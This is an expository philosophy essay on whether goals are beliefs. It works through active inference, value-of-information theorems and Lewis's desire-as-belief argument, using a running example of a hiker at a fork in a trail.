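Q(*o* | plan) is the probability of each outcome if the agent follows the plan. P\*(*o*) is the agent's prior preference, a probability distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent wants. Risk is the divergence between these two distributions. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be, on average, about what it would observe even if it knew its situation.

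Suppose the hiker's prior preference gives 0.9 to finding water and 0.1 to not finding it. She predicts water with probability 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right, so

risk(left) = 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31

risk(right) = 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 0.75

If she can tell at once whether she has found water, the ambiguity is zero on both branches, and she goes left. Fuller versions of the formula also lower a plan's score if she expects to learn from it, so she might explore even if she had no preference about the outcome.

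The result agrees with the expected utility calculation, and there is a close mathematical connection between the two. Sajid and colleagues note that one can interpret a reward function as the logarithm of a prior preference. If U(*o*) is the reward or utility of outcome *o*, the corresponding preference is

P\*(*o*) = exp(U(*o*)) / Σ exp(U(*o*′)), summed over all outcomes *o*′.

The hiker's preference of 0.9 for finding water and 0.1 for finding none means that finding water has a utility ln 9, or about 2.2, higher. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the preference.

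But minimising risk differs from maximising expected utility. Sajid and colleagues explain that the agent aims to match the preferred distribution rather than to get the best outcome as often as it can. If there were two further branches, one certain to lead to water and the other with a 0.9 chance of it, the certain branch would have a risk of about 0.11. The other would have a risk of zero, because it matches her preference exactly, so she would choose the less reliable branch. That choice would make sense if 0.9 were a forecast she wanted to be accurate, but it makes little sense if 0.9 measures how much she wants water.

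A modeller can avoid this result by making the preference more extreme. Doubling the agent's utilities raises the 0.9 to about 0.99, and she then takes the certain branch. In ordinary decision theory, doubling every utility would not change her choices.

### Whether a prior preference is a belief

The calculation uses two probability distributions over the same outcomes. The hiker gives finding water a probability of 0.6 if she goes left, while her prior preference assigns it 0.9. If she learns that the spring is dry, her expectation falls to 0 but her preference stays at 0.9. She then expects no water but still wants some, a combination that Yon and colleagues said a single state could not represent.

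Many proponents nevertheless call both distributions beliefs. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, which describes a preference for a course of action as simply a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter. They reply that in Bayesian theory "belief" can mean any probability distribution, whatever its function. A belief in the ordinary sense ought to change when the evidence does, but the hiker makes no mistake if she keeps her 0.9 when the spring turns out to be dry.

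Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer took a similar line in 2022. According to Junker and colleagues, they argue that some terms in the formula for expected free energy act as desires, so an organism the theory describes can still have desires in the everyday sense. On this reading, a preference is called a belief in the mathematics but functions as a desire. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, write in *Active Inference* (2026) that active inference "explicitly preserves" the distinction between beliefs and desires. Six years earlier, Friston had co-written the sentence that Yon and colleagues criticised.

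Junker and colleagues illustrate the separation with an agent that prefers seeing red but explores an entirely blue world. The model stores the agent's beliefs about where it will see each colour in one set of numbers and its preferences in another. The standard equations update the beliefs but not the preferences, so the agent still prefers red after it has come to expect blue everywhere.

Separate storage isn't enough, though, if the same evidence updates both sets of numbers. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 model by Sajid and others in which the agent learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. They compare it to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that he likes spaghetti best. In the model's simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek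 out the obstacles. An agent like this might never come to want something other than what it expects. To learn what is worth wanting, it needs some way to judge how good an outcome is that doesn't depend on how often the outcome occurs.

In active inference, the prediction that an agent makes true is about which plan the agent will follow. In the standard model, the prior probability that the agent will follow a plan is proportional to exp(−expected free energy). For the hiker, this gives a probability of about 0.61 to going left and 0.39 to going right, and one common rule is to take the most probable action. The 0.61 is a prediction that she will go left, and it helps cause her to do so. It is therefore more like an intention, as cognitivists understand intentions, than a goal. Unlike an intention, however, it doesn't settle what she will do until she applies the rule. It also depends on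 her preference for water, so it can't explain why she has that preference.

### An experiment with four kinds of preference

An agent's preferences also affect what it learns. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) compared four kinds of agent in a simulated three-by-three grid. Each agent started in the top left corner, and its goal was the bottom right. It always knew which square it was on but had to learn where its moves would take it. Of the 256 possible four-move plans, six reached the goal. For each kind of preference, the researchers trained ten agents for 200 episodes of five steps.

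A "hard" preference put nearly all the probability on one square, and a "soft" one spread it across several squares, with more on those nearer the target. Some agents had the same preference throughout, while others had a different one for each step. Torresan and colleagues call the use of these step-by-step preferences to mark out a route to the goal "goal shaping".

| | Soft preference | Hard preference |
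|---|---|---|
| With goal shaping | Slower to learn, with some failures even after episode 17 | Every agent reached the goal from episode 8 onwards |
| Without goal shaping | At the goal 15% of the time | At the goal 14.2% of the time |

The percentages in the bottom row are probably shares of all steps, since an agent that needs four moves to reach the goal can spend at most one step in five there. If so, unshaped agents succeeded in roughly three episodes out of four. Their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered. The gap between 15 and 14.2 per cent is small, and there were only ten agents of each kind, so it is weak evidence that soft preferences work better without shaping.

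Torresan and colleagues trace many of the unshaped agents' mistakes to the way the formula scores unfamiliar plans. Suppose, for example, that an agent gives the goal square a preference of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The agent knows that one plan will reach the goal on the fourth move. That plan puts it on the wrong square after each of the first three moves, at a risk of about 4.6 each time, so the total risk over four moves is about 13.9. The agent knows so little about a second plan that all nine squares seem equally likely after every move. The second plan's risk is only about 1.9 per move, or 7.6 in total, so it gets the better score.

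With hard preferences and goal shaping, the known plan matches the preference at every step, so this doesn't happen. In the other agents, a second term in the model counted against unfamiliar plans, but it didn't always outweigh those plans' low risk. The agents often moved correctly anyway because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans in which it came next.

Shaping also had a drawback, because the shaped agents settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid. The unshaped agents eventually found all six routes, which Torresan and colleagues suggest might help them if something blocked a path. All the agents learned about the grid from experience, but the researchers gave them their goals, so calling the goal a prior belief does not explain where it comes from. Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing a preference distribution is effectively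 the same task as designing a reward function.

### Goal-models

Richard Ngo, an artificial intelligence researcher, draws a different lesson from predictive processing. In his 2026 essay *On Goal-Models*, he proposes that an agent has a goal-model, which is the same type of thing as its world-model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. He describes the idea as unfinished and says he doesn't know what a world-model is.

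Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function gives a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. An architect may have a detailed goal-model of a great cathedral, including how its parts should fit together, without being able to score every building that falls short of it. She can still see which change would bring a design closer to it.

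An agent can therefore compare the world as it is with the world as it wants it to be, and reduce the difference. The hiker's risk figures are a simple example, because they measure how far her predicted outcomes are from her preferred ones. Ngo thinks utility functions can't account for this kind of distance. A commenter on the essay suggests that if an agent discovers that something it valued doesn't exist, a goal-model that represents how its aims fit together might also help it work out what to pursue instead, whereas a list of scores would not.

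The disadvantage appears when an agent has to choose between gambles. Ngo accepts that an architect may have no answer when asked whether she would prefer one chance of building one cathedral or a different chance of building another. He thinks this is often the wrong question, because great architects don't compromise on their vision. But the hiker has to answer this kind of question at the fork. Her prior preference lets her do so because it gives each outcome a number, as a utility function does, but it has none of the internal detail of the architect's plan.

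Ngo's distinction between steering and selecting partly addresses this. A rocket locked on to a target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss by a given amount. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, so she first has to select a plan by asking how likely it is to work. Ngo suggests that such selections serve another kind of steering, in which people adjust their lives to fit an idea of who they are. When another commenter asks why people prefer some identities to others, Ngo replies that the preferred identities fit better with earlier ones, and that these preferences ultimately go back to what the brain has rewarded. If so, something must distinguish good outcomes from bad ones before there is a model of the goal.

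Another commenter describes a system that comes closer to having nothing but predictions. Its designers train it on records of games, tell it to assume that the player wins, and let it make whatever move it then predicts. It has no utility function and often plays well, but it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win. Suppose such a system learned from records of hikers, and those who found water usually carried heavy packs, because experienced hikers carry more and know where the springs are. If it assumed success, it would pick up a heavy pack. To avoid this mistake, it would have to predict the effect of carrying the pack, not just what someone who finds water is likely to carry.

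## The view that goals are where the acquisition of beliefs starts

An agent's goals affect what it learns. In the grid experiment, the agents whose preferences marked out a single route learned less about the rest of the grid than the other agents did. On the fifth view, goals generally lead agents to look for beliefs, but are not beliefs themselves. A hiker could ask far more questions about a mountain than she could answer in a lifetime, so she needs a reason to look into some of them and ignore the rest.

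### Looking for what one does not know

Plato's *Meno*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* dates to about 385 BC, contains an early puzzle about how a search for knowledge can begin. Socrates says he has no idea what virtue is, and suggests that he and Meno look for the answer together. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates turns this into the dilemma that people can't inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

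The dilemma leaves out partial knowledge. The hiker knows there is a spring on one of the two branches and would recognise it if she saw it, but she doesn't know which branch it is on. That is enough for her to have a question and to tell when she has answered it, but it doesn't explain why she asks about the spring. She doesn't know how many stones are on the path either, and she could count them if she wanted to.

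The American philosopher Charles Peirce thought that inquiry starts with doubt. His 1877 essay *The Fixation of Belief* describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and belief as a calm one that they are content to stay in. He calls the struggle "inquiry", and the irritation of doubt "the only immediate motive for the struggle to attain belief". But plenty of uncertainty irritates nobody, and doubt is most troubling when it gets in the way of something a person is trying to do. The hiker doesn't mind not knowing the number of stones, but not knowing where the spring is bothers her because she is thirsty. Peirce's own example also connects doubt with action. The Assassins, a sect whose members would rush to their deaths at their leader's command, believed that obedience would bring them everlasting happiness, and he says they would not have acted if they had doubted it.

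Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, compared the mind to a searchlight, which shows nothing until someone points it somewhere. He rejected the idea that the mind is a bucket that experience fills through the senses. In *Science*, the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls telling a class of physics students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. NPTEL's *Methods of Science*, a lecture from an Indian online course, quotes his conclusion that "the problem always comes first".

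A problem is not quite the same as a goal, though. Popper held that scientists choose what to observe partly based on theories they already have, and a theory is more like a belief. His searchlight theory shows that people don't collect observations at random, but not how much their goals determine what they observe.

### The value of information

Decision theory can separate the two influences. Evidence is useful to an agent if it would lead her to make a better choice, and the value of information measures how much better she expects the choice to be:

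value of information = Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) − max EU(*a*)

The sum is over the possible results *e* of looking, and each maximum is over the acts *a* open to her. EU(*a* | *e*) is the expected utility of *a* once she has conditionalised on *e*. The formula compares the utility she expects if she looks before choosing with the utility she expects if she chooses now. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces this way of valuing evidence to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

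Suppose a ranger at the fork has two accurate maps, one of springs and one of viewpoints, and offers to show the hiker one of them for free. If all she wants is water, her best option without a map is to go left, with an expected utility of 0.6. The spring map would show the spring on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4, and either way she would take the correct branch. The viewpoint map would leave her credence that the spring is on the left at 0.6 whatever it showed, so she would still go left.

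spring map: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

viewpoint map: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

If she wants only the view, each branch is worth 0.5 to her without a map. The viewpoint map would raise the value of her choice to 1, and the spring map would leave it at 0.5.

| | She wants water | She wants the view |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the spring map | 0.4 | 0 |
| Value of the viewpoint map | 0 | 0.5 |

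The best argument for the fifth view is a case in which two hikers reach the fork with the same credences about the mountain. One wants water and the other wants the view, so they ask for different maps. A minute later, the first knows where the spring is but still has no idea where the viewpoint is, while the second knows where the viewpoint is but is still only 60 per cent sure about the spring. Their earlier credences can't explain this difference, because they were the same.

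The same calculation works for someone with mixed aims. Suppose reaching the water is worth 1 to a hiker, reaching the viewpoint is worth *v*, and the two values add. The spring map is still worth 0.4. The viewpoint map is worth nothing if *v* is below 0.2, because she would go left wherever the viewpoint was. If *v* is above 0.2, the viewpoint map is worth 0.5*v* − 0.1, which is more than 0.4 only if *v* is more than 1. So she should ask for the map of whichever place she wants to reach more.

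Evidence can also be relevant to a goal but have no practical value. Before she meets the ranger, the thirsty hiker could check the left branch for hoofprints. If she finds some, her credence that the spring is on the left rises to 0.75. If she finds none, it falls to about 0.57. She goes left in both cases, so checking doesn't help her. If she could also go back to a tap that works seven times out of ten, she would go left if she found prints and turn back if she didn't. Checking would then raise her chance of getting water by 0.008. Her reasons to seek evidence therefore depend on her options as well as her goal.

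Gathering evidence usually takes time, effort or money, and Pettigrew subtracts the value of these from the value of the evidence. He also compares gathering evidence with other things the person could do, such as making a sandwich. Someone who cares only about a particular decision should stop inquiring once nothing she could discover would change her choice, or once any evidence that might change it would take too much time, effort or money to gather. In these cases, a goal determines both whether an inquiry should begin and when it should end.

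### Why free evidence never lowers expected utility

In these examples the value of information is never negative. That is true in general if looking is free, the possible results are such that exactly one is true and she will learn which, and looking doesn't affect what the acts lead to. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let *b* be the act that is best according to the agent's present credences.
2. EU(*b*) = Σ P(*e*) × EU(*b* | *e*), because her present credences are the average of those she might have after looking.
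3. For every result *e*, max EU(*a* | *e*) is at least EU(*b* | *e*), because she can still choose *b* after looking.
4. Therefore Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) is at least EU(*b*), which is what she expects if she chooses now.

Looking first is strictly better if there is some chance of a result that would make *b* no longer one of her best options. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the proof to tax policy. If every American state had the tax regime that maximized its residents' total income, the country's total income would be at least as high as under any single national regime.

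The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version of the proof in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that Leonard Savage had proved a form of it in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched one in two unpublished pages in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence*, argues that Hosiasson's paper also anticipated Good's argument, and that philosophers had neglected it. According to Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, Hosiasson mentioned an unpublished paper by Ramsey as her inspiration.

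Ye's intuitive explanation in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* is that evidence helps by making more plans available. Without a map, the hiker can only plan to go left or to go right. With the spring map, she can also plan to take whichever branch the spring is on, and she can still follow either of the old plans.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that looking will leave her better off. In an example of Pettigrew's, someone thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy outside. Staying in is worth 8 to him. Going out is worth 14 in the sun, 6 in the wind and 1 in the rain. He would stay in, but if he learns that it isn't raining he will go out. If it is windy, learning this truth leaves him 2 worse off. If it is sunny he gains 6, and if it is raining he stays in as before, so on average he gains about 1.3 by finding out whether it is raining.

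### When it is better not to look

Sometimes looking changes the outcome. Skyrms recalls a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Knowledge can also spoil an experience. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. If she reads a plot summary first, she will no longer enjoy the novel and will choose the biography. The summary is free and accurate, but she is right not to read it. If reading the novel without knowing the villain and reading it with that knowledge count as different acts, then looking takes away one of her options, and Good's theorem assumes that it doesn't.

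The theorem can also fail for people whose credences are imprecise. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player can bet that the next ball will be yellow or black, or that it will be yellow or red. Pettigrew describes a cautious rule under which the player should choose the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest. The chance of yellow or black is exactly two-thirds, while the chance of yellow or red might be as low as one-third, so the player bets on yellow or black.

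Now suppose someone offers to tell her, before she bets, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least one-third, while the chance of black might be zero, so under the rule she bets on yellow or red. Looking first means choosing the bet she now thinks is worse, so she should refuse the offer. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem fails on several plausible rules for imprecise credences. They favour rules that only permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to.

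Neth's objection applies even to someone with precise credences. Good's proof assumes that people are certain they will conditionalise on what they learn. Even someone who always does so can have reason to doubt that she will, since she could, for instance, have a stroke. Neth describes a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either pays $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, so at first it is best not to bet. An accurate weather forecast would raise one horse's chance to three-quarters, making a bet on that horse worth 25 cents on average. But the gambler might misread the forecast and back the wrong horse, which would lose her $1.25 on average. If she thinks there is more than a one in six chance of this, she should not listen to the forecast.

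Ahmed and Salow discuss a stranger case, from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In Pettigrew's version, a clock has no numbers and one hand, which points to one of the twelve hours. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within an hour on either side. If it points to 2, she learns only that it points to 1, 2 or 3. She can't tell that this is exactly what she has learned, because then she could work out that the hand points to 2. Two of these three numbers are odd, so she becomes more confident that the number is odd when it is even. Likewise, she becomes more confident that it is even when it is odd. She is therefore better off not looking before she bets on whether the number is odd or even.

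Philosophers who think that people can always tell what their evidence is reject this description of the clock. If the description is right, Pettigrew notes, she should still look when betting on whether the hand is in the first six hours or the last six, because the same glance would help her with that bet. Ye argues that more evidence would never be worse than less if the person were certain to follow whichever plan seemed best beforehand. In the odd-or-even case, that might mean looking at the clock and declining both bets whatever she saw.

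These cases limit the theorem, but they don't count against the view that goals determine what people have reason to find out. The reader avoids the summary because she wants suspense, and whether the glance is worthwhile depends on which bet the person wants to win.

### Whether goals come before beliefs

A more serious objection is that the value of information depends on credences as much as on utilities. Neither map would be worth anything to the hiker if she didn't care what happened to her, or if she were already certain where everything was, which is the first half of Socrates' dilemma. The second half corresponds roughly to having no credences at all, which would leave her with no possible results to average over.

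Her goal already depends on her belief that there is a spring, and she wouldn't ask for the ranger's map unless she thought it was accurate. Perhaps she got these beliefs by asking in the village that morning, because she expected to get thirsty. But then she must already have believed that the villagers knew the mountain. Every inquiry that starts from a goal also starts from earlier beliefs, and we can ask where those came from too.

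Popper compared a similar regress, between hypotheses and observations, to the question of whether the hen or the egg came first. A hypothesis comes before any observation, but it follows earlier observations, which depended on an earlier kind of hypothesis. He thought the regress ends in expectations an animal is born with, such as a baby's expectation of being fed. But a baby presumably also wants to be fed from birth. If the regress ends there, it ends in a creature that has both an expectation and a desire or, as some proponents of active inference might say, a single state that is both. In either case, the goal does not come before all beliefs.

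Many beliefs also arrive without any search. Pettigrew mentions evidence that comes "unbidden" as people walk down the street or chop vegetables. The hiker believes that it has thundered whether or not she was listening for it. Evolution may have favoured good hearing in animals because it helped them survive, but that doesn't mean she was trying to find anything out.

NPTEL's lecture considers and rejects the related objection that problems themselves arise from observations. One could defend Popper by pointing out that two people may hear the same thunder although only one sees a problem in it: a hiker still below the summit has to decide whether to turn back, while someone at home does not. This is a good reply if the issue is where problems come from. But both people now believe that it has thundered, and neither needed a problem to acquire that belief.

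### Curiosity and the value of accuracy

That evening at home, the hiker wonders which branch the spring was on. She found water elsewhere and will never go back. No decision depends on the answer, so the formula gives it no value, but she may look it up anyway. Skyrms suggests that knowledge may be "an end in itself", and Neth says that people care about learning the truth for its own sake.

Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when people don't know which decision they will face, as long as they take account of which one it is when it arises. Preparing for unforeseen decisions may therefore explain why it is useful to be curious in general, but it doesn't explain why she looks up this spring, since she is sure she will never need to know where it is.

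A better reply is that accurate credences can be valuable in themselves. Pettigrew describes a second theorem, which Graham Oddie proved in 1997. It replaces the utility of the act that a credence leads to with the accuracy of the credence. If the squared gap between a credence and the truth measures inaccuracy, the hiker's credence of 0.6 that the spring is on the left has an expected error of

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

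The spring map would reduce this to zero. The viewpoint map would remove an expected error of 0.25, since she is slightly more uncertain about the viewpoint. Even the check for hoofprints, which couldn't affect her choice, would reduce her expected error about the spring by about 0.004. Oddie proved that free evidence never lowers a person's expected accuracy, and raises it whenever the evidence might change their credences. His proof needs the same assumptions about evidence as Good's, and a suitable measure of accuracy.

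The hiker can expect looking at the map to make her credence more accurate, even though the measure is suitable only if everyone expects their own credences to be more accurate than any others. She expects a credence of 0.6 to have a lower error than 0.5 or 0.7. But if she looks at the map, her new credence will depend on where the spring is. It will be 1 if the spring is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, and she expects that to be more accurate than keeping 0.6 in both cases.

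Valuing accuracy also differs from wanting relief from doubt, which Peirce called the only immediate motive for inquiry. If she wanted only relief, she could toss a coin and firmly believe whatever it indicated, but this would raise her expected error from 0.24 to 0.5.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine which question she should look into, however. If she cared equally about every truth, she would have as much reason to count blades of grass as to study the fundamental nature of reality. Pettigrew therefore gives more weight to accuracy about the propositions that matter more to the person. With equal weights, the hiker should look at the viewpoint map, because 0.25 is greater than 0.24. But if she gives the spring even 52 per cent of the weight, the spring map becomes the better choice. These weights help determine what a curious person looks into, as thirst helps determine which path the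 hiker takes at the fork, and they are not estimates of where anything is.

Accuracy can also conflict with other aims. If someone thinks the clock's hand is equally likely to be at any of its twelve positions, a glance will improve her accuracy on average but make her lose her bet on whether the number is odd or even. Pettigrew says she then has to decide how much accuracy is worth in practical value.

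If the curious hiker looks up the spring to have an accurate credence, accuracy is one of her goals. Curiosity is then compatible with the fifth view, but the explanation is less informative than it was for thirst. Thirst is separate from the question of where the spring is, and it explains why that question matters to the hiker. Saying that a curious hiker has the goal of finding out where the spring is mostly repeats that she wants to know. If every inquiry counts as having a goal for this reason, then inquiry starts from goals by definition.

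### What a starting point can be

Goals can explain why an agent investigates one thing and not another, but they can't be the starting point in the sense of existing before any beliefs, and they aren't the source of every belief. Beliefs also help explain what an agent investigates, since two equally thirsty hikers might ask for different maps if one of them thought the ranger had mislabelled the maps. But beliefs about the mountain can't by themselves make one question more worth answering than another. For that, the hiker has to want something, even if only to know the answer.

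A goal is also not a starting point in the way that a premise is. The thirsty hiker's goal is a reason to look at the spring map, but not a reason to believe that the spring is on the left. If the ranger showed the same map to both hikers, they should end up with the same credence about the spring, whatever either of them wanted. (Whether goals can still bias a search, through the evidence that people choose to gather, is a separate question.)

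The example of the two hikers also doesn't prove that a goal is never a belief. The hikers have the same credences about where things are, but on Gregory's view they have different beliefs about which place they have stronger reason to reach, and those beliefs could lead them to consult different maps.

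## Lewis's proof against equating desire with belief in goodness

David Lewis offered a proof against the view that wanting something is believing it good, whereas most objections rely on examples, such as Sam the psychopath or the worker who feels drawn to drink paint. Lewis turned one version of the view into an equation and argued that a rational person can stop satisfying it just by learning something.

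Lewis's 1988 article *Desire as Belief* (Gregory's later book has the same title) starts with a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is an affable old friend of yours. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that appointing Meane would be good. An opponent of Hume might say that your belief has moved you to act against your desire. Lewis replies that you also wanted to hire the best candidate, although this was a "cold" desire, one you felt no enthusiasm for. The opponent can accept this and say that the cold desire simply is that belief. Lewis set out to refute this suggestion, which he attributed to only "one sort of opponent".

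### Turning the view into an equation

In *Desire as belief II* (1999, first published in 1996), Lewis notes that belief and desire both come in degrees and both concern propositions. The view that desire is belief in goodness can therefore be stated precisely as the desire-as-belief thesis, on which a rational person wants something exactly as strongly as she believes it good. Decision theory has rules for how degrees of belief should change and how desires depend on them, so one can check whether the strength of a desire still equals the degree of belief in goodness after a person learns something.

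To measure desire, Lewis used the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, in which every proposition has a desirability, including propositions about things that the agent can't influence. The desirability of *A* is the average value of the ways in which *A* could be true, with each weighted by how likely it is if *A* is true:

V(*A*) = Σ P(*S* | *A*) × V(*A* and *S*), summed over a set of possibilities *S*, exactly one of which obtains.

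Suppose a friend of the hiker's went up the mountain ahead of her with an empty bottle. She doesn't know whether he drank from the spring, or whether the spring is clean or contaminated. It is worth 1 to her if he drank clean water and 0 if he drank contaminated water. She thinks the spring is equally likely to be clean or contaminated, whether or not he drank. The desirability of his having drunk is therefore

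0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Lewis wrote *A*° (pronounced "A halo") for the proposition that *A* is good, and left his opponent free to decide what goodness consists in. The thesis is then that, for every proposition *A*,

V(*A*) = P(*A*°)

The hiker thinks her friend's drinking would be good provided that the spring is clean, so her credence that it would be good equals her credence that the spring is clean. That credence is also 0.5, so the equation holds.

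Because credences run from 0 to 1, desirabilities have to fit the same scale, with 1 for what is certainly good and 0 for what is certainly bad. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, allow the defender of the thesis to choose the scale in this way as long as there is some limit to how good or bad things can be. (More than one pair of credences and desirabilities can represent the same preferences anyway.)

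### How the proof works

Say the hiker has a credence of 0.5 that her friend drank. She asks a ranger who knows what happened whether at least one of two things is true: her friend drank, or the spring is clean. The ranger truthfully answers yes. This rules out one of the four possible combinations, the one in which her friend didn't drink and the spring isn't clean, and she conditionalises on the answer.

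| | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| He drank, and the spring is clean | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He drank, and the spring is contaminated | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He didn't drink, and the spring is clean | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He didn't drink, and the spring is contaminated | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that the spring is clean has risen to 2/3, so she is now more confident that it would be good if he drank. But the answer rules out neither of the two cases in which he drank, and they are still equally likely. The desirability of his having drunk is therefore still 1/2, so the equation now fails.

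Lewis's proof shows that this doesn't depend on the details of the example. It runs as follows:

1. If the thesis is true, V(*A*) = P(*A*°), and the equation still holds after the agent learns that *A* is true. Her credence in *A*° will then be P(*A*° | *A*), so the new desirability of *A* must equal P(*A*° | *A*).
2. Learning that *A* is true doesn't change the desirability of *A*.
3. Therefore P(*A*° | *A*) = P(*A*°), which means that *A* and *A*° are independent.
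4. They must stay independent after every permissible change of belief.
5. But if all four combinations of *A* and *A*° are possible, learning that at least one of the two is true raises P(*A*°) and leaves P(*A*° | *A*) as it was. They are then no longer independent.

The second step is the invariance assumption. Williams (2010) explains in *Counterfactual desire as belief* why it looks safe. The desirability of *A* is the average value of fully specified outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is if *A* is true. When the hiker learns that her friend drank, her credences conditional on his having drunk stay the same. If the values of the outcomes also stay the same, so does the desirability of his having drunk.

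Hájek and Pettit argue that even a looser connection between desire and belief would fail, because the gap between them can be large and either can be the higher. Suppose the ranger had said instead that the two things were not both true. The hiker would then have a credence of 1/3 that the spring was clean, but the desirability of her friend having drunk from it would be zero, since he could only have drunk contaminated water. Desire and belief would be neither nearly equal nor in a fixed proportion.

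The proof allows exceptions. An agent who has already ruled out one of the four combinations may be able to satisfy the equation, but Williams remarks that a thesis that holds only in such cases has surely failed. In 1995 Horacio Arló Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi gave a related result, stated in the title of their article, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

Lewis's 1988 proof was harder and used Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. If a strong wind muffled the ranger's answer, the answer might raise the hiker's credence that at least one of the two things is true from 0.75 to only 0.9. Her credence that the spring is clean would then rise to 0.6, and the desirability of her friend's having drunk would again stay at 0.5. In general, the credence in *A*° changes according to a linear function and the desirability of *A* according to a ratio of two linear functions,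 so the two do not stay equal except in trivial cases. By 1996 Lewis thought this proof "needlessly complicated" and replaced it with the argument from independence.

### Desire and conditional belief

In the ranger example, the desirability of the friend's having drunk always equals the hiker's credence that the spring is clean *given that he drank*. Huw Price proposed in 1989 that opponents of Hume should put this conditional credence into the equation:

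V(*A*) = P(*A*° | *A*)

This rejects the equation Lewis started from but keeps his assumptions about rational belief. It is also a natural way to read the view, since people considering whether they want something usually imagine that it happens and ask whether that would be good.

*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis argued that Price's equation is another way of writing V(*A*) = P(*G* | *A*), where *G* is the single proposition that something objectively good happens. On this view, two rational people who start with the same credences and learn the same facts must want the same things. Lewis called this a form of anti-Humeanism "but not the right form". He wanted to refute opponents who think that beliefs determine desires but allow rational people with the same information to want different things.

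That complaint concerns which position Price was defending. Lewis did not try to refute the position itself, and someone who thinks some things are objectively good may be content to hold it. The hiker who wants water and the hiker who wants the view would then have to differ in their beliefs about what is good, or one of them would have to be less than rational.

John Broome also replaced the equation. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, holds that a rational person wants something to the degree that she expects it to be good, allowing for many degrees of goodness. If *G*ᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*, then

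V(*A*) = Σ *i* × P(*G*ᵢ | *A*), summed over all degrees *i*.

Suppose the hiker thinks that if her friend drank, the world is equally likely to be good to degree 10 or 4. If each fully specified world is as desirable as it is good, then by Jeffrey's formula the desirability of his having drunk is 7.

Anyone who accepts Jeffrey's theory will therefore find Broome's equation hard to reject, but it does little to settle whether desires are beliefs. Broome says Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. They will disagree about what makes a world good, since a Humean will say this ultimately depends on what people want. Williams adds that the beliefs that matter in this equation are about how good complete outcomes are, whereas opponents of Hume usually also want to explain how a belief such as "giving this money to charity would be good" can move someone.

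Even Broome's equation may not be entirely safe. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, argues that only trivial cases satisfy both the equation and three further conditions he considers reasonable. A defender of the equation would have to give up one of those conditions.

### A causal measure of desire

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek keep the link between desire and unconditional belief but reject Jeffrey's desirability as the measure of desire. They suggest that an opponent of Hume could escape Lewis's proof by adopting causal decision theory, which assesses an act by what it would cause.

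Williams illustrates the difference with John F. Kennedy's assassination. If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did. But if Oswald *hadn't* shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. Jeffrey's desirability relies on the first kind of supposition, in which we treat *A* as news. Causal decision theory relies on the second kind, in which we consider how things would have gone if *A* had been true.

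This solves the problem in the ranger example. After the ranger's answer, the news that her friend drank would make the hiker less confident that the spring was clean, but his drinking wouldn't have contaminated it. On the causal measure, the value of his having drunk is her credence that the spring is clean, 2/3, which matches her belief that his having drunk would be good.

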